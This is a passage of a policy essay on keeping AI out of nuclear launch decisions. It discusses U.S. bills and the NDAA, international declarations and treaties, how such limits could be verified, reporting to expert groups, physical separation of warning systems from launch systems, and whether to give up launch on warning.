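
The fiscal 2026 act does not appear to have turned this policy into a ban. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft as the Senate Armed Services Committee's first attempt at this kind of regulation. The act's one relevant change, which concerned the number of silo missiles, made launch on warning harder to give up.

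### The ban proposed for 2027

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office argued in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". American officials have rarely defended the norm on principle in this way. In the next sentence, however, her office gives a practical reason again, calling such decisions "too risky" for machines.

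The Senate committee then put a ban into its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the base text, the version members start from. Slotkin told NOTUS for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that a provision only gets that far if both parties agree on it.

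Slotkin's wording covers the execution of a launch, while the committee's covers the decision to start one, so a program that transmitted and carried out a president's order might violate the first and comply with the second. Neither version deals with the information a president receives. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting, but Liang notes that the committee left out that restriction.

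By mid-November the ban was still not law. The House had passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Liang describes the House committee's version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. In the Senate, a vote to open debate had failed for reasons unrelated to AI, including the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain after the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. But one of the proposal's supporters, Senator Jack Reed, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its AI rules.

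### What a statute adds

A president can change the Pentagon's own rules quickly. The current version of Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to produce a new version within 90 days, Small Wars Journal reports. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing requirement into law, so a later president would need Congress to remove it.

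Whether a use of AI is lawful also matters more now. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. If suppliers can't set their own limits, the limits have to come from law. Section 1638 does not clearly make any use of AI in a nuclear launch unlawful, whereas the committee's ban would.

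The most serious legal doubt about a ban is whether it could bind the president, who might claim that, as commander in chief, he can ignore limits on how he uses weapons the country already has. No court could settle that question in the six minutes before a launch. Congress has clearer authority to refuse to fund a system. A ban would therefore have most of its effect years before a crisis, when a Pentagon lawyer refuses to approve a contract or an engineer asks whether the project is legal.

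Foreign governments could read the law but could not tell whether the Pentagon was obeying it. American legislators have a better chance, because they can question officials in secret. Both chambers' bills would also require the Pentagon to track failures of its AI systems, and the Senate's version includes near-misses. These records could show that a program described as advisory had nearly set off something more serious, if the people who ran it reported the incident.

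Even an effective American statute would bind only one of the nine nuclear-armed states. Other countries could pass similar laws, but these would do little to constrain a leader who controls the legislature and the courts.

### Would a ban on the last step approve the rest?

A rule that reserves only the final decision for humans could make every earlier use of AI look acceptable. The American texts give this objection some support. Before stating its policy, section 1638 lists the opportunities AI offers for early warning networks and planning, and Encode presented the section as allowing AI in early warning. The Senate committee combined its nuclear ban with advice to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. If the ban passes, a contractor selling software that picks nuclear targets could reasonably point out that senators had a proposal to forbid such software and didn't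 adopt it.

A narrow rule can also use up political attention. Legislators who have banned "killer robots with nuclear weapons" may feel they have dealt with the subject, although hardly anyone was proposing such robots and the ban does not cover the software that shapes a president's information. Kimball, who wants new legislation, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

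Still, there is little evidence that such rules cause armed forces to adopt more AI. Strategic Command linked its use of AI to a Pentagon-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce, and it would probably have bought much the same software if Congress had never passed section 1638. Without the ban, the country would have that software and no limit on AI in the launch decision itself. Chris McGuire, who wants AI throughout NC3 but a president making the final decision, would even see official approval of AI in the earlier steps as an advantage.

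Careful drafting would answer part of the objection. Congress could specify that the ban does not authorise any other use of AI in nuclear operations, and require a yearly classified report on AI in warning and targeting. The objection is most convincing against a ban that has neither provision and that legislators treat as settling the matter.

### A declaration by the five recognised powers

The United States has made one promise with Britain and France and another with China. A joint declaration would bring all four countries into a single text and add Russia. American officials asked China and Russia for matching statements in 2024, and Kimball would accept "coordinated action" by the nuclear-armed states if they won't sign a binding agreement. A declaration would put each country's reputation at stake, because a later leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to repudiate a commitment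 made jointly with four other governments.

One precedent is discouraging. In January 2022 the same five governments jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin put his nuclear forces on a special alert. His critics could quote the declaration, but it did not prevent the threats.

A more basic objection, from the AI Frontiers essay, is that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. On this view, a declaration only records what leaders already want. That is probably true of most leaders today, but a declaration is meant to restrain a later leader who wants something else, and governments can only write one while it still requires them to give up little.

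A declaration would be more useful if it were specific. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and start with goals they can easily reach. If the five named even three actions that a person must always perform, such as confirming that an attack is real, choosing the response and sending the order, they would partly define "critical" for the first time. The declaration would still not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

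The governments would also need a place to negotiate. Su and colleagues propose the summits on responsible military AI, one of which produced the Seoul blueprint, and the working groups of an initiative on creating the conditions for nuclear disarmament. Kimball is less hopeful about the summits, because they cover too many subjects and lack American, Russian and Chinese support. The five could instead negotiate among themselves. Those talks would be easier to keep to one subject but would leave out the countries most eager for a result.

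### A treaty, and how anyone would check it

Kimball considers "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate, and the obvious alternative is a binding treaty. It would oblige later governments to keep humans in control unless they formally withdrew, and a withdrawal would alert other countries. But conditions for a new treaty are poor. New START, the last agreement to cap the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The major powers voted against even the non-binding resolution 80/23, which the Observer Research Foundation attributes to a wish to avoid later commitments that might limit their strategy.

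The strongest objection to a treaty is that nobody could verify it. Lin calls any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable" and advises states not to rely on one.

Older treaties dealt with objects that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles. It prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Any trained inspector could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

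A state can also change software faster than it can change missiles. Digging a silo takes months, but replacing a program can take minutes, so an inspector who approves the code one day knows little about what is running the next.

Even a government that was following the norm would have good reason to keep inspectors out, since rivals who understood its warning software could work out how to deceive it. Other states could therefore learn very little from a refusal, because a government that was breaking the norm would refuse too.

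Imperfect checks would still help. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has automated its launches. If an inspection that catches 30% of violators and never accuses an innocent state finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 15%. If the inspection catches 80% of violators, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that inspectors should look for whatever is hardest to hide, even if it is only part of what the treaty covers.

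### Ways round the verification problem

One approach is to inspect equipment while keeping software secret. Kimball wants AI that assists with early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and he opposes using AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets. For further discussion, he refers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's article in the December 2025 issue of Arms Control Today, *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control*. An inspector could in principle confirm the first limit by tracing cables and watching a crew work, without reading any code. The second limit concerns what a program is for, so it would be as hard to verify as anything else about software.

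A state might also show that its launch equipment is too simple to run modern AI. Until 2019, an American system for sending emergency messages to the nuclear forces ran on 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks and were too limited for anyone to hide a neural network in them. But old equipment has faults, and a state that had modernised would be reluctant to go back to it.

Inspectors could partly address the problem of changing software with a standard calculation that turns any program into a short string of characters, called a hash. If anyone alters the program, the hash changes. A government could give its rivals the hash of its launch software and let inspectors recompute it later. A match would show that the copy they checked had not changed, and the hash itself would not reveal how the program works. But a match would not show what the program does, or that the computer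 they inspected is the one connected to the missiles.

Some breaches would come to light without inspections. A state that automated its launches to frighten others would have to tell them, because a system they didn't know about couldn't deter them. Under a treaty, that announcement would be an open violation. A treaty would help much less against a secret system built for retaliation, or against a gradual loss of human control through software upgrades, which the government itself might not notice.

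Lin concludes that each state should start with its own systems. A government knows what software it has bought and can restrain itself without anyone's agreement. Such restraint gives its rivals no assurance, but it reduces the danger the government creates for itself and for them.

### Regular reports to experts

Diplomats have long used confidence-building measures to reduce mistrust through openness and contact when they can't verify a limit. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures may suit military AI better for now than formal arms control, because AI could change a great deal during negotiations.

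Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report to a standing group of government experts on the AI-assisted tools in their nuclear command systems and the steps they have taken to reduce the risks. The group would also consider further limits. The proposal builds on resolution 80/23, which asks states to publish their policies. Under Kimball's plan, states would report regularly and the experts could question them.

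Repeated reports would help the norm survive changes of government, because each new administration would have to sign the next report and its officials would have to ask whether the old description was still true. Other states could also compare the reports from year to year. If a government missed a report, or left out a sentence it used to include, such as "a person confirms every attack warning", they would be alerted to a possible change that they could not have seen in the software.

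Because governments would write their own reports, one that had broken the norm could lie, and a cautious one could write at length without revealing anything useful. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the milder request in the resolution, so they would probably resist a stronger one. A first request might be limited to descriptions of the human steps in a launch, which the United States has largely made public already. During an alarm, even good reports would help a president only in that his officials might already know whom to call in the other capital.

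### Keeping warning apart from launch

In the Arms Control Association's firebreak, a person would carry each warning across a gap between the warning software and the launch system. Unlike a law or treaty, this gap would work without anyone having to remember it. If the software falsely detected an attack, it could not launch missiles because it would have no connection to the launch system.

Kimball also mentions automated "tripwires" that would block any step towards nuclear use unless a human had approved it. If these tripwires are software, they are less dependable than a physical gap, such as a missing cable, because software can fail or an enemy can alter it.

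A successor government could reconnect the systems, but it would need engineers, money and some time, and more people would know about the work than about a change of policy. The Pentagon, however, plans to link NC3 to its wider command network, and each added link makes it harder to be sure that a gap is complete. Shanahan warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that failures in separate parts could compound. He recommends the precautionary principle, which here means keeping AI out of a task until there is good evidence that it is safe.

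The gap would not improve the president's information. Saltini and Pan, writing in War on the Rocks in 2024, list several weaknesses of AI in nuclear command, including false outputs, reasoning that nobody can follow and exposure to cyberattack. A physical gap helps with the last by blocking a hacker's route from the warning computers to the launch system. It would not stop a leader from believing a false warning that a messenger carried across by hand. Separation therefore protects the narrow rule that no machine may launch a weapon, but the earlier tests of real control, such as an independent source of information, must also be met.

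### Giving up launch on warning

Blair, Kimball and many other arms control advocates want the nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation, so that a leader would have time to discover that an alarm was false.

The simplest way to commit to absorbing an attack before responding is for the president to announce it, but an announcement is also the easiest commitment to reverse. A successor, or the same president under pressure, could change the plan within minutes. American experience gives reason to doubt such promises, since General Butler's planners prepared for launch on warning while official policy was to ride out an attack.

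A second way is to make the missiles slower to fire, for instance by storing some of their parts separately, so that nobody could launch them in a panic. But in a serious crisis each side would want to reassemble its missiles before the other did, and either might mistake the other's hurry for preparations to attack.

The most durable way to strengthen the norm is to get rid of the missiles that have to be launched early. Lin observes that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would face less risk from false warnings, although he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. A later president would need years to rebuild the force. Removing the missiles would also partly avoid the verification problem, because rivals could use satellites to check that the silos were empty or demolished. They could then see that the main reason for a hurried launch was gone without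 knowing anything about the software.

However, Congress has forbidden the Air Force each year since fiscal 2017 to deploy fewer than 400 of these missiles. The 2026 defense authorization act made that minimum part of permanent federal law, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Congress has thus bound future governments more firmly to keeping the missiles than to keeping humans in control of them. A president could still decide not to fire the missiles on warning, but could not remove them without Congress.

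One serious argument for keeping the silo missiles is that an enemy would need hundreds of warheads to destroy 400 scattered silos and could not disguise the attack. Without the silos, the enemy would only have to hit a few bomber and submarine bases and then find the submarines at sea. Finding them is very hard now, but better sensors and AI might make it easier, and a country that had dismantled its silos would then have less to fall back on. For now, submarines carry more than half of the deployed American strategic warheads, so the United States can wait for proof more safely than most nuclear powers can. A country with few or no submarines might reasonably refuse to follow the American example.

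Waiting for proof of an attack also raises the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, which is that a first strike may kill the leader before he can order retaliation. The longer he plans to wait, the more it matters who can give that order if he dies. A government that gave up launch on warning without protecting its communications and deciding which people would take over could find an automatic system more attractive.
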